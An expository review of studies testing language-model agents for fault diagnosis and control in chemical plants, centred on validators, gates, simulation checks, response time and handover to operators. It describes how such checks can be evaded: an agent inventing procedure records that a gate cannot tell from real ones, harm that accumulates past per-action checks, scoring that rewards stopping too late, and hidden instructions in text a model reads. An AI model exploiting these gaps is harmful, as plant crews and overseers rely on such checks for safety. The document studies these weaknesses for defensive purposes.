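When a monitoring program supplies the diagnosis, a language model can still help run the tools and interpret their output. In *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, Liang and Sin (2026) used the model to operate the diagnostic tools and explain their results. The agent wrote reports but took no action on the plant.

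Liang and Sin tested ten language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama models, as fault-diagnosis agents. The agent had two tools, a single neural network and a combination of several such networks, both trained on Tennessee Eastman data with 21 types of fault. It had to call the single network first and accept its answer if the network was at least 95 per cent confident. Otherwise it had to call the combined tool and tell the operator about the alternatives. The models were tested on 100 samples, half of them chosen because the diagnosis was uncertain.

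No model exceeded an accuracy of about 0.83, even those that followed the tool-calling rule every time. Liang and Sin attribute this limit to the tools, since a model that relies on them has no information beyond their output. Commercial models generally did well, while open models tended to choose the wrong tool more often and write worse reports. Model size was a poor predictor of performance, and GPT-4o mini did about as well as GPT-4o.

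These scores need careful interpretation. A language model graded the answers and gave half a point when the true fault appeared only among the alternatives. In one example, the agent named fault 15 with about 30 per cent confidence and listed fault 21 at 29 per cent. Its first choice was wrong, so the diagnosis earned half a point, but the report received the top mark for quality. Stating uncertainty honestly helps an operator, but a high report score does not mean that the operator would have investigated the right fault first. The tool-calling rule was also simple enough to implement in a few lines of ordinary code.

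*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) examined whether adding a language model to a diagnostic tool makes the diagnosis better or worse. The main test used 150 simulated Tennessee Eastman runs with six possible classes. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, diagnosed each run from a summary of the measurements, then again after seeing the answer from a specialist program that used a standard statistical method trained on earlier runs.

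| Source of the diagnosis | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7 |
| Language models with the specialist's answer | 77.4 |
| Specialist program alone | 83.3 |
| Perfect choice between the two | 92.8 |

The specialist's answer made the language models more accurate, but they were still about six percentage points less accurate than the specialist alone. The two made different mistakes, so choosing correctly between them every time would have raised accuracy to nearly 93 per cent. The models usually erred by relying too much on their own diagnoses. They failed to adopt the specialist's answer in 140 of the 295 cases where only the specialist was right, and switched to a wrong answer in 15 of the 99 cases where only the model was right.

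The prompt described the specialist's answer as prior information rather than physical evidence, which may have encouraged the models to discount it. But the gap remained when Kim explicitly told the models to weigh the two sources, and more reasoning did not clearly close it. Kim also chose a specialist that made enough errors for the comparison to be informative, so the gap could be larger or smaller with another tool.

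Kim's models had a single set of measurements, while Alhazmi's could revise a diagnosis over many hours with fresh data, so their scores are not directly comparable. Kim's 65 per cent is probably the better guide to how often a model's first answer would be right. A fault that needs a specific response within minutes may leave no time to revise that answer. Where a good specialist program exists, an agent should be allowed to overrule it only if the agent's changes have been shown to improve the results.

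### Which models researchers have tested

Kim's test included some of the newest models, but they only had to choose a diagnosis from a list. The closed-loop tests used older or smaller models. Alhazmi ran Sonnet 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5.5. Published closed-loop plant tests do not yet appear to include Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the failures of GPT-4o-mini in particular do not show the limit of what current models can do.

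The latest closed-loop test also used small models, which a plant could more easily run on its own computers. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a reactor and distillation column with 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stopped the plant when no agent intervened. With a validator in place, agents using GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B reduced that number to between five and eight. In four scenarios, the condenser had lost its cooling and none of the single actions the researchers evaluated could keep the plant running, so a more capable model restricted to one of those actions would also have failed.

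## How proposed actions are checked before they reach the plant

A validator can wrongly accept an action that harms the plant or wrongly reject one that would have saved it. Wrong rejections are easy to overlook, but in an abnormal situation doing nothing often ends in a trip. If pump A stopped and a validator rejected every proposal, the agent could do no harm, but the column would still shut down. Vyas and Mercangöz therefore judge validators by what happens to the plant rather than by how many proposals they reject.

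### Four kinds of check

The simplest validators check each proposal against a list of the plant's equipment, a fixed range for each setpoint and the actions the agent is allowed to take. They need little more than the control system's configuration, and they always give the same result for the same proposal. They would stop an agent from starting a pump that does not exist or setting the drum level to 140 per cent. But they would accept "start pump B" even if the reflux drum was empty, because pump B is on the list and the agent is allowed to start it.

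Other validators require evidence and completed procedure steps. The agent submits a record of the readings it relied on and the checks it made, and software compares this with the rules for that action. For pump B, the rules might require a motor status of "stopped" for pump A, a reflux flow near zero, a drum level of at least 20 per cent and a field operator's confirmation that the suction valve is open. Engineers must first turn the procedures into such rules, which can be a large job, since *From Detection to Action* notes that the structured plant information its agent used often exists in industry only as loosely organised documents. The rules also do not predict what an action will do, so an agent could satisfy all of them and still start pump B on a blocked line.

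A simulation can predict the effect of a proposed action. Software copies the plant's current state into a digital twin, applies the action and compares the result with doing nothing. The comparison could show, for example, the surge of cold reflux that follows if pump B starts while the reflux valve is wide open. The simulation needs a good model of the process, an accurate starting state and a model of whatever has gone wrong. It cannot show events after the simulated period ends, or the effect of a fault that is missing from the model.

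The fourth option is to have a second language model review the proposal. This is the easiest to build because it needs neither encoded rules nor a simulator. It can also consider things nobody has formalised, such as a note in the shift log about work on pump B. However, the reviewer has only the text it receives. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026), which is about designing plants rather than operating them, warns that a reviewer built on the same model as the agent is not truly independent. The paper also describes such reviewers as slower and less predictable than fixed checks, and treats their output as evidence for a human reviewer.

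### Keeping the language model away from the controls

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes a four-layer framework called Autonomous Action Execution. The language model works only in an observation layer, where it reads plant states, measurements, drawings and procedures and proposes actions. Ordinary software then verifies the proposals with fixed checks and executes them, so the model has no part in the final decision.

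The verification software stores the piping and instrumentation diagram as a graph of connected equipment. It checks that each item in a proposal exists and that a controller can operate it, which is true of a valve but not of a thermometer. It also checks the proposal against the item's fail state (the position it takes when it loses power or air) and traces the effects on downstream equipment. Each scenario also has its own list of forbidden actions.

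Schall tested the framework on five invented scenarios, three of them based on the Tennessee Eastman process. In a series of 50 runs, the language model proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70 per cent of runs, and the software caught every invalid proposal in the categories it covered. It also caught every error in those categories in a set of 43 proposals written to test it.

The high rate of unsafe proposals is a good reason to check them before they reach the plant. The perfect detection rate is less informative than it looks, because a validator that looks up every tag will always flag one that doesn't exist. The tests show that the validator works as designed, but not how many harmful actions fall outside its categories. The detection rate also doesn't measure how many good proposals the validator rejects.

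### OperAItor's plant, faults and agents

Testing whether checks change the outcome requires running the same faults with different validators, as Vyas and Mercangöz did with OperAItor. Its simulated plant converts isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then separates the acetone in a ten-tray distillation column at about four tonnes an hour. No such plant exists, because the researchers altered the chemistry so that the reaction would run in liquid at about 63°C. The plant has eight control loops and five pairs of pumps, with one pump in each pair on standby. The agent cannot bypass any of the plant's 11 protective interlocks, six of which shut it down.

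Ten of the 20 scenarios have a single fault, such as a pump trip, a leaking reflux drum, a condenser that loses most of its cooling or a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low. The others combine two or three faults. The researchers first ran each scenario without an agent, leaving the faults in place, to find out when the plant would stop. In the tests, they kept the faults in place until at least ten minutes after that time, so an agent could not succeed just by waiting.

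A statistical program watched for departures from normal operation. Once it confirmed one, a diagnosis step ranked the likely faults, and other software looked up the related equipment and possible responses. The language model then proposed up to three commands. It could change a setpoint or the feed rate, start a standby pump, request emergency cooling, open a valve to relieve the reactor's pressure, or do nothing. If the validator rejected the proposal, the model received the reasons and could try up to three more times.

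All four models were small: GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, where the last figure in each name except the first is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each ran all 20 scenarios under five settings:

- no check, except that the control system could execute the command
- review by a second call to the same language model
- simulation of the next 30 minutes
- rule-based gates
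- the same gates plus a simulation.

That makes 100 runs per model. All four models did these runs on an event-driven schedule, in which the agent made one decision when the disturbance began and another only if a new top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. GPT-5 nano also repeated its 100 runs on a schedule that let it make a new decision every five minutes while the monitoring program still detected a fault, which brought the total to 500.

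### The gates, from T0 to T4

The gates come from ADMIT, a framework that *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way to grade an agent's advice offline. OperAItor uses the gates on live decisions. Vyas and Mercangöz co-wrote *ADMITBench*, so in OperAItor they were partly testing their own method.

| Gate | What the software checks | Example of a failure on the column |
|---|---|---|
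| T0, record | The record is complete and its references are valid | The agent names a pump that is not in the plant's records |
| T1, evidence | The cited evidence is in a trusted log and is sufficient for the action | The agent cites a pump alarm that never sounded |
| T2, hazard | The record identifies the relevant hazard | The agent proposes starting pump B but does not mention the filling drum |
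| T3, permission | The agent has the authority, the plant is in a suitable operating mode, the procedure steps are complete and the action meets rules on confidence and reversibility | The agent starts pump B before putting the reflux controller in manual |
| T4, consequences | A 30-minute simulation crosses no protective limit and keeps enough safety margin | Pump B would empty the drum |

Software compiles the trusted log from measurements, alarms and pump states. The language model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. Misra and colleagues give no score to a proposal that fails any gate, however well it does at the others.

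*ADMITBench* has three levels of authority: giving advice, proposing actions for a person to approve, and acting within set limits. An agent's authority may shrink during an event, for example when readings become unreliable, but the agent cannot expand it by describing a stronger action as necessary. Correct answers can include holding, escalating, or telling the operator to verify a reading. In one of the distillation cases, the agent has no authority to act and has to escalate.

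T4 uses a numerical safety margin. If a variable has a normal value n, a high limit L and a present value s, its margin is

(L − s) / (L − n).

For a low limit, the formula is (s − L) / (n − L). Both formulas give a margin of 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. The plant's margin is the smallest of these margins. T4 finds the plant's lowest margin over the 30 minutes, both with and without the proposed action. It rejects the action if the simulation crosses a limit or if the action reduces the lowest margin by more than 0.2.

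In OperAItor, the column normally runs at 1.00 bar, and the plant stops at 1.35 bar. Suppose the pressure would peak at 1.14 bar if no action were taken. The margin would then be (1.35 − 1.14)/(1.35 − 1.00), or 0.60. Suppose also that this is the smallest margin on the plant. T4 accepts an action that raises the peak to 1.175 bar, which leaves a margin of 0.50. It rejects one that raises the peak to 1.245 bar, which leaves 0.30, even though the plant would not stop.

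Suppose a third action lowers the column's peak to 1.07 bar but heats the reactor to 71.2°C. The reactor normally runs at 62.6°C and has a limit of 74.9°C, so its margin would be 3.7/12.3, or 0.30. T4 rejects this action too, even though it helps the column.

The stand-alone simulation check uses the same simulator but a different rule. It looks for a proposal that brings the plant back to normal. If none does, it can still use the best one if that is better than doing nothing. T4 has no such fallback, so when a trip is coming within half an hour whatever the agent does, it rejects an action that would only delay the trip. The simulation check could use that action to gain time.

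### How many scenarios ended in a stop

The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, that ended in a plant stop. The comparison figure without an agent is 18.

| Model and schedule | No check | Second language model | Simulation | Gates T0–T3 | Gates T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
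| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each setting only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. They also converted the outcomes into money, but about 90 per cent of the loss without an agent came from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the savings add little information beyond the number of stops.

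Most of the table shows no clear benefit from checking. The exceptions are Llama, which is the smallest model, and GPT-5 nano on the repeated schedule. GPT-5 nano may have needed checks more on that schedule because an agent that can intervene every five minutes has more chances to do harm. However, the two schedules also differed in diagnosis method and in the feedback the model received after a rejection, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of decisions.

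On the repeated schedule, the simulation check accepted the agent's first proposal in only 3 per cent of decisions. Much of the check's benefit therefore probably came from making the agent try alternatives and choosing the best one, as well as from blocking bad actions.

Review by a second copy of the same language model did worst. With it, stops rose from nine to 11 for GPT-5 nano on the repeated schedule and from 13 to 15 for Llama. The reviewer approved some proposals that preceded trips and rejected others that could have helped. It was instructed to consider whether an action would move the plant towards a protective limit, but it could not calculate this. The tests covered only small models reviewing their own proposals, so a larger or different reviewer might do better.

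The gates often rejected a proposal because of faults in its record rather than in the action itself. Commonly, procedure steps were missing or in the wrong order, or the evidence was not in the trusted log. This extra work raised GPT-5 nano's token use on the event-driven schedule from 0.9 million without checks to 4.8 million with gates T0–T3. All 100 of its runs on that schedule still cost only $1.58. Time could matter more on a real plant, but the simulated plant stood still while the agent and validator worked.

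### Why the weakest model gained most

Most of Llama's improvement from 13 stops to seven probably came from the four scenarios with a single pump trip, where there were no bad actions to filter out. Without checks, Llama did nothing in these scenarios, and the plant stopped. With gates T0–T3, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes of the fault.

With the gates, the model had to fill in a structured record and received feedback on what was wrong with each attempt. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that this helped Llama produce a usable command. The settings with gates also used a language model to plan the response, which the other settings may not have done. The researchers therefore credit the whole arrangement rather than the rules alone.

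Llama had nine stops with T4 and seven without it. The difference may be due to chance, or T4 may have rejected actions that would have helped, such as those that only delay a trip.

The three larger models had less to gain from a validator. A single pump trip is usually easy to fix by identifying the failed pair and starting the standby pump, and these models seem to have done this without help. Most of the remaining stops came from seven difficult scenarios, four in which the condenser lost its cooling and three with a leaking reflux drum. In these scenarios, a validator can reject a bad proposal but can't generate a good one. Mistral's seven stops under every setting fit this explanation, as does Alhazmi's finding that Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort did equally well without a validator.

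Vyas and Mercangöz tested this more directly by submitting 20 deliberately bad proposals to the gates offline, one for each scenario. The gates blocked 12. Of those, four were attempts to bypass a protective function, six were requests for emergency cooling or pressure relief without the required evidence, and two were setpoint changes made without completing the procedure steps. The paper does not explain why the other eight got through. If those eight were as inadmissible as the rest, the gates performed poorly, given that their rules came from a complete description of the plant.

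### The leaking drum

In one drum-leak scenario, a legitimate command made the fault worse. The leak began ten minutes into the run. With no agent, the drum became too empty and the plant stopped at about 46 minutes. When GPT-5 nano ran unchecked on the repeated schedule, it lowered the setpoint for the drum level. The level controller then withdrew more product, so the drum drained through both the product line and the leak. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, 13 minutes after the leak began instead of 36.

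A check on fixed limits would have accepted this command if the new setpoint was within its range. Gates T0–T3 might also have accepted it if the agent had cited the falling level and confirmed that the controller was working in automatic. A simulation that includes the leak shows the drum running empty. With the simulation check, the agent cut the feed and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. The column then needed less reflux, and the drum held enough liquid until the leak ended.

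### When no single action is enough

In the four cooling-loss scenarios, the condenser kept only a fifth of its effectiveness. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a set of permitted actions offline, each by itself, starting from the moment the monitoring program confirmed a fault. The actions were starting a standby pump, changing the feed rate, relieving pressure, applying emergency cooling, and changing the temperature setpoint at the top or bottom of the column. No single action kept the plant within its limits. A program that always chose the admissible action with the largest safety margin escalated in all four cases.

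This does not prove that nothing could have kept the plant running. The agents could combine up to three commands, and a series of actions might have worked where a single one failed. If nothing would have worked, the right response was to escalate early or carry out a controlled shutdown. An agent that recognised this would get no credit for it in a count of plant stops. A validator would also have been correct to reject every attempt to keep producing.

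### What the checks can miss

Gates enforce whatever rules they contain, including wrong ones such as the nuclear plant's reversed radiation check. Misra and colleagues warn that incomplete procedures or incorrect safety constraints can produce misleading verdicts. If maintenance staff connected pump B to another column and nobody updated the rules, a gate would approve starting the pump. OperAItor could not expose this weakness because software generated its rules from the same definitions as the simulated plant, so the rules always matched the plant.

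The evidence can also be wrong. Gate T1 confirms that a reading is in the trusted log, but the log would also include readings from a sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low. The agent also keeps its own record of the procedure checks it has made, and a gate that has only this record cannot distinguish a completed check from an invented one. On the column, the control system could confirm that the reflux controller is in manual, but not that pump B's hand-operated suction valve is open.

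The simulated twin in OperAItor was an exact copy of the plant, with the true state of every vessel and every active fault, so it contained the right fault even when the agent's diagnosis was wrong. On a working plant, the twin would have to rely on a diagnosis like the agent's, and the diagnosis step used on the event-driven schedule ranked a real fault first in only 14 of the 20 scenarios. A twin without the drum leak would predict that the drum would settle at its new, lower setpoint, and the check might well accept the command that brought the trip forward. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that they did not test an imperfect model, so their results for the simulation check and T4 may be too favourable.

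Even a perfect simulation can miss a problem if it covers only thirty minutes. In the drum-leak scenario, the plant stopped at minute 46 when no agent intervened. A simulation that started at minute 12 would end at minute 42, so doing nothing would appear to keep the plant running. Engineers can simulate a longer period, but the simulation then takes longer to run and its errors have more time to grow.

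Harm can also build up from steps that each look acceptable, as it did in two of the trips in Alhazmi's study. Suppose the plant's margin is 0.80 and the agent takes five actions that each lower it by 0.15, leaving a margin of 0.05. T4 could accept all five, because it compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, when the earlier actions have already lowered the margin.

Something similar happened without T4 in an OperAItor scenario in which the reactor's hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity. Without an agent, the plant stopped after about 178 minutes. On the repeated schedule, GPT-5 nano kept it running longer by cutting the feed and changing the pressure setpoint several times, both in a run with no check and in one where a second language model reviewed each proposal. The changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the reflux drum slowly emptied.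 The plant stopped at about 237 minutes in one run and 246 in the other, after the researchers had removed the original fault. The later stop came only about two minutes before the test ended, so a slightly slower decline would have counted as a success.

A stricter validator could simulate the whole series of actions and compare it with a run in which the agent never intervenes. This would help when an agent interferes with a plant that would have recovered by itself. It would have been little use in the vent scenario, where the plant stopped about an hour earlier without an agent than with one.

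## Response time, safe shutdown and handing control back to people

On a real plant, a fault keeps developing while an action is being checked. The process safety time is the period between a fault and the hazardous event if nothing is done. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) divides it into the time until the safety instrumented system trips and the time that system then has to prevent the hazardous event. An agent meant to avoid a trip can use only the first part. In that time, software has to detect the fault, the agent has to diagnose it and choose an action, the validator has to check the action, the equipment has to carry it out, and the plant has to respond.

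For a variable that moves steadily towards a limit, the time left is

(limit − present value) / rate of change.

After pump A stops, the distillation column's reflux drum fills at ten percentage points a minute. An alarm at 80 per cent therefore leaves two minutes before the drum is full.

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, made such estimates for a xylene column and corrected them with a simulation, because real rates change. They looked at high pressure, high temperature at a compressor and low liquid level. In each case, the time between the alarm and the limit was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends as a minimum when safety depends on an operator's response. They concluded that these alarms could not count as effective protection. A fast agent might help in such events, but it would have little room for delay.

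### The time budget for a reflux pump trip

The OperAItor simulator includes a fault much like the trip of pump A. The reflux pump stops 10 minutes into the run. If no agent intervenes, the plant trips 16.9 minutes into the run because too little liquid is left on the column's bottom tray. An agent therefore has 6.9 minutes, or 414 seconds, to act. The interval is the same in another scenario, where the pump stops at 15 minutes and the plant trips at 21.9.

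In a separate test, the monitoring program confirmed this fault within two minutes, which leaves 294 seconds for everything else. Vyas and Mercangöz report the average time per decision, including checks and retries, in seconds:

| Model and schedule | No check | Second language model | Simulation | Gates T0–T3 | Gates T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 21 | 29 | 167 | 42 | 143 |
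| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 8 | 20 | 118 | 28 | 99 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 66 | 96 | 336 | 219 | 398 |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 76 | 66 | 405 | 196 | 361 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 138 | 164 | 109 | 90 | 191 |

Vyas and Mercangöz do not add these times to the detection time. For Mistral with the simulation check, the total would be 120 + 405 = 525 seconds, so its command would arrive almost two minutes after the trip. Mistral with gates T0–T4 and Qwen with either kind of simulation would also be too late. The benchmark did not show these delays because it paused the simulated plant while the agent and validator worked. The researchers disclose this and warn against treating the results as a demonstration of real-time operation.

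The sum is rough because the averages cover all 20 scenarios, and a simple pump trip may need fewer retries than most. The event-driven schedule can also start a decision when an alarm sounds, before the monitoring program has confirmed a fault. But even with instant detection, a 405-second decision would leave only nine seconds for the standby pump to start and the reflux to run down ten trays. The paper does not report how late the pump could start and still prevent the trip.

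Most of the other faults allow more time. The plant trips about 13 minutes after the condenser loses its cooling, 71 minutes after the feed pump stops and 168 minutes after the hydrogen vent begins to lose capacity. The monitoring program took 8.5 minutes to confirm a vent fault, which would do little harm with 168 minutes available. A running clock would therefore probably have changed the outcome in only a few scenarios.

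A time budget based on averages also leaves no margin for slower-than-average responses. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) discusses a common rule of thumb that a safety function should respond within half the time available to it. Half of 414 seconds is 207 seconds, and if detection took two minutes, the agent would have 87 seconds left. Only nine of the 25 settings in the table are that fast, and none of the nine includes a simulation. The rule is meant for protective equipment, where the margin allows for valves that stick and sensors that slow down with age, and Dearden calls it somewhat arbitrary. It is still a useful warning, because a fast fault leaves no time for the most thorough checks.

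### Where the time goes

Much of the delay comes from the computers and models used in the test. When GPT-5 nano ran on the event-driven schedule with the simulation check, simulating the plant took 117 of the 147 minutes that the agent and validator spent on decisions, so a faster simulator would shorten the delay. The three models that ran on the researchers' own graphics processor took 22 to 115 seconds per call, while GPT-5 nano ran on its provider's servers.

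*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured much shorter delays in language models that direct a humanoid robot. A local copy of Qwen3 8B typically responded in 1.3 seconds, compared with 66 seconds for an unchecked decision in OperAItor. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks were different and an OperAItor decision may involve several calls.

The robot tests also show that delays can far exceed the typical value. GPT-4o mini had a median response time of 4.4 seconds, but one response in 20 took 13 seconds or more. In an early run with a Claude model that reprocessed the whole conversation at every turn, the median rose from 17.6 seconds near the start to 85 seconds near the end. A plant agent could slow down similarly during a long upset, as its record of readings and actions grows. The paper recommends leaving time-critical limits to fixed monitoring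 programs.

Vyas and colleagues treat latency as one of four constraints on using such agents in a plant. They consider cloud models acceptable when a decision can take tens of seconds, but recommend models run on site, or stored answers, for faster processes. A cloud service also exposes process data to another company, and the plant relies on that company's service to recover from a fault. If the connection fails during an upset, the crew has to take over without warning. However, the cloud model was the fastest in OperAItor, so a site that moves its model in-house may need better hardware to get faster responses.

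The second constraint is converting drawings, interlock lists and operating limits into a form the agent can use. Vyas and colleagues expect this to be the largest cost, partly because people still have to review anything that affects safety. Third, the agent has to work with the existing safety layers. The tutorial recommends logging every proposal with the validator's decision and the outcome. It also recommends separating plant controls from office networks, because an attacker could hide instructions in text that the model reads. Fourth, a provider may change a cloud model without notice, so a site should record the model version behind each decision and replay past faults after every update. These are recommendations from people who build such agents, and the tutorial gives no performance figures. Replays should also measure response times, since an updated model could give the same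 answers too late.

### Why stopping the plant is not free

If an agent runs out of time, it can fall back on stopping the equipment. This is often enough for a robot arm, but a chemical plant still contains hot, pressurised and reactive material after it stops, and the crew later has to start it again. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) describes start-up as a particularly vulnerable time.

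AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) lists reasons why starting up after a shutdown is difficult. Feed tanks may be empty, hand valves may be in the wrong position and equipment may be new or modified. The instructions may be inexact, and the crew may be inexperienced with the steps, tired from long hours during the shutdown and under pressure to resume production. CSB (2017), a notice from the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, adds that crews run many automatic systems under manual control during start-up. An agent that relies on the regulatory loops to hold the plant steady would lose part of that support during start-up, when the work is hardest.

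In its digest of start-up and shutdown accidents, CSB cites an estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. It also cites a 2010 study in which half of refinery incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Both figures are old, and the first rests on accident data published in 1992, so neither is a good guide to the exact risk today.

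One accident in the digest involved a distillation column that was already shut down. In 2002, workers at First Chemical's plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, believed the column was isolated, but it still held 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene. Steam leaked through hand valves and heated the chemical until it decomposed. Five weeks after the shutdown, the column exploded and injured three workers. CSB recommends that crews keep monitoring the temperature and pressure of equipment on standby. An agent that orders a shutdown should also keep monitoring the equipment afterward.

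Stopping too late can be worse. At the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022, an upset spread from one unit to others, and the operators received more than 3,700 alarms in 12 hours. Flammable liquid naphtha filled a pressurised vessel, and staff released some of it to the ground, where the vapour ignited. Two employees died, and CSB's *Board Action Report* (2025) puts the damage at $597 million. According to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, the refinery failed to shut down or switch to hot circulation in time. Hot circulation is a state between running and stopping, in which a unit keeps hot liquid moving without normal production. A distillation column has a similar state called total reflux, in which the crew stops the feed and returns all the condensed liquid to the column. This requires a working reflux pump.

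A benchmark's scoring can encourage an agent to stop a plant too late. OperAItor charged $20,000 for each stop, including $15,000 for the restart. That was more than half of the roughly $34,000 that a fault-free plant earned over all 20 scenarios combined. Coming close to a limit carried no penalty in itself, so an agent tuned to such a score would learn to keep the plant running for as long as possible.

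### Acting, waiting, escalating or shutting down

An agent has four choices during an upset, and each can be wrong:

| Choice | When it is suitable | How it can go wrong on the column |
|---|---|---|
| Act | A known remedy fits the evidence, and there is time to stop the plant if it fails | The agent starts pump B on a blocked suction line and loses two minutes |
| Wait | The disturbance is likely to correct itself, and no limit is near | The drum fills while the agent collects more readings |
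| Escalate | The evidence conflicts or the action needs approval, and a person has time to respond | The operator receives the problem one minute before the drum is full |
| Shut down | Nothing else is likely to work in the time left | A failed flow meter causes the agent to stop a healthy column |

A sensible way to choose is to work backwards from the limit. Suppose that the drum will be full five minutes after pump A stops, that cutting the steam takes half a minute, and that the procedure allows two minutes for the reflux to recover after pump B starts. The agent then has to start pump B within two and a half minutes of pump A stopping to leave time to cut the steam if pump B fails to deliver. To also give an operator two minutes to study the problem after a failed start, it has to start pump B within 30 seconds. It should therefore alert the operator when it starts the pump, without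 waiting to see whether the start succeeds.

This calculation depends on a good estimate of the time left. OperAItor's monitoring program assumes that a reading will keep changing at its current rate, and Vyas and Mercangöz warn that the result is not a validated prediction of the trip time. A reading that accelerates will reach its limit sooner than estimated, so an agent that waits should recalculate often. Waiting is still the right choice for many small disturbances, and the agents in Alhazmi's study waited too little.

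An agent may also keep acting after its approach has failed. Vyas and Mercangöz reran six scenarios in which GPT-5 nano had failed, adding information such as an operating manual and process descriptions, and tried the larger GPT-5 mini. Neither change helped consistently. In several runs, both models kept proposing more reflux while the reflux drum was draining, even though their input included the drum level.

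A fixed limit on attempts can stop this. In the tutorial by Vyas and colleagues, control passes to an engineered safety fallback when the agent runs out of attempts. They suggest counting repeated failures of the same kind instead of all failures, so that an agent making progress can continue. *From Detection to Action* also includes a fallback for cases with no acceptable plan. For a fast fault, there should also be a time limit, since four attempts may take eight seconds or several minutes.

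Neither OperAItor nor Alhazmi's study shows whether a language model can tell when to call a person or shut the plant down. In OperAItor's live runs, the agent had no command for doing either. When the validator rejected every attempt, usually no new command went to the plant. An agent that recognised a cooling failure early could have given a crew most of the 13 minutes before the trip to respond, if it had been able to call them. Alhazmi's agents could order a shutdown, but the scoring counted it as a failure.

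Someone must also be ready to receive the agent's escalation. If a site relies on an operator's response to an alarm to prevent a major accident, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* calls for extra training, testing and documentation, and a message from an agent should meet the same standard. The message should give the time left, the evidence and every change the agent has made. For example, if the agent hands over the column between steps 3 and 5 of the pump procedure, the reflux controller is still in manual. An operator who does not know this may expect the loop to correct the flow.

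### What happens to the people who take over

In her 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the others to the operator, who also has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and their attention declines within about half an hour.

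Taking over is also difficult because the skill fades without practice and because the operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. If an agent hands over the column four minutes after pump A stops, the operator has about one minute before the drum is full.

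Bainbridge also pointed out that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. When a line slowly clogs, for example, the reflux loop opens its valve a little further each day. An agent that adjusts setpoints could hide a fault for longer and leave the crew a plant with less room to recover. Bainbridge warned that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, and that their successors will not have those skills. The most reliable automation may therefore need the most spending on training, because its crew gets the least practice.

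OperAItor's results suggest how this could happen with agents, since the larger models usually coped with single pump trips but seldom with cooling failures or leaking drums. If a plant used such an agent, its crew would have fewer easy faults to practise on but would still have to handle the hard ones.

Aviation provides some of the best evidence on lost skills. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Process operators mostly diagnose and decide, so the pilots' trouble with thinking tasks is the more worrying result for them.

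People may have little time to respond when automation hands control back to them. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings, and they stalled the aircraft. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. An agent running a plant is also likely to hand over when its readings conflict, so the operator may have to handle a fast-moving problem with bad data.

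In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments on automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload when it worked, but left people performing worse and understanding the situation less well when it failed. Less automation is therefore not always safer, and the right balance depends on how often the agent fails and how well the crew trains for those failures. Simulator sessions in which the agent fails partway through an upset would give operators some of the practice they lose when the agent runs the plant.

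### Agents that only advise

One reply to Bainbridge is that an agent can leave the operator in charge by only giving advice. The operator still has to follow the plant, make the decision and carry it out, and so keeps practising. This is a good argument for the advisory products that vendors now sell, but it depends on the kind of advice. In the analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, the harmful effects were most likely when automation went beyond interpreting information and began to select actions. An agent that recommends "start pump B" is already selecting an action, even if a person presses the button. One that reports "the drum is filling and there is no reflux; check the pump and the flow meter" leaves more of the diagnosis to the operator. This kind of advice takes longer to use, so it suits slow faults better than fast ones.

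*NuHF Claw*, the proposed advisory system for nuclear control rooms, monitors the operator as well as the reactor. One part links each procedure step to the screens and controls the operator needs. Another simulates human attention and memory to predict how long the steps will take and where the operator may become confused. A third uses a language model to estimate the chance of human error in the current conditions.

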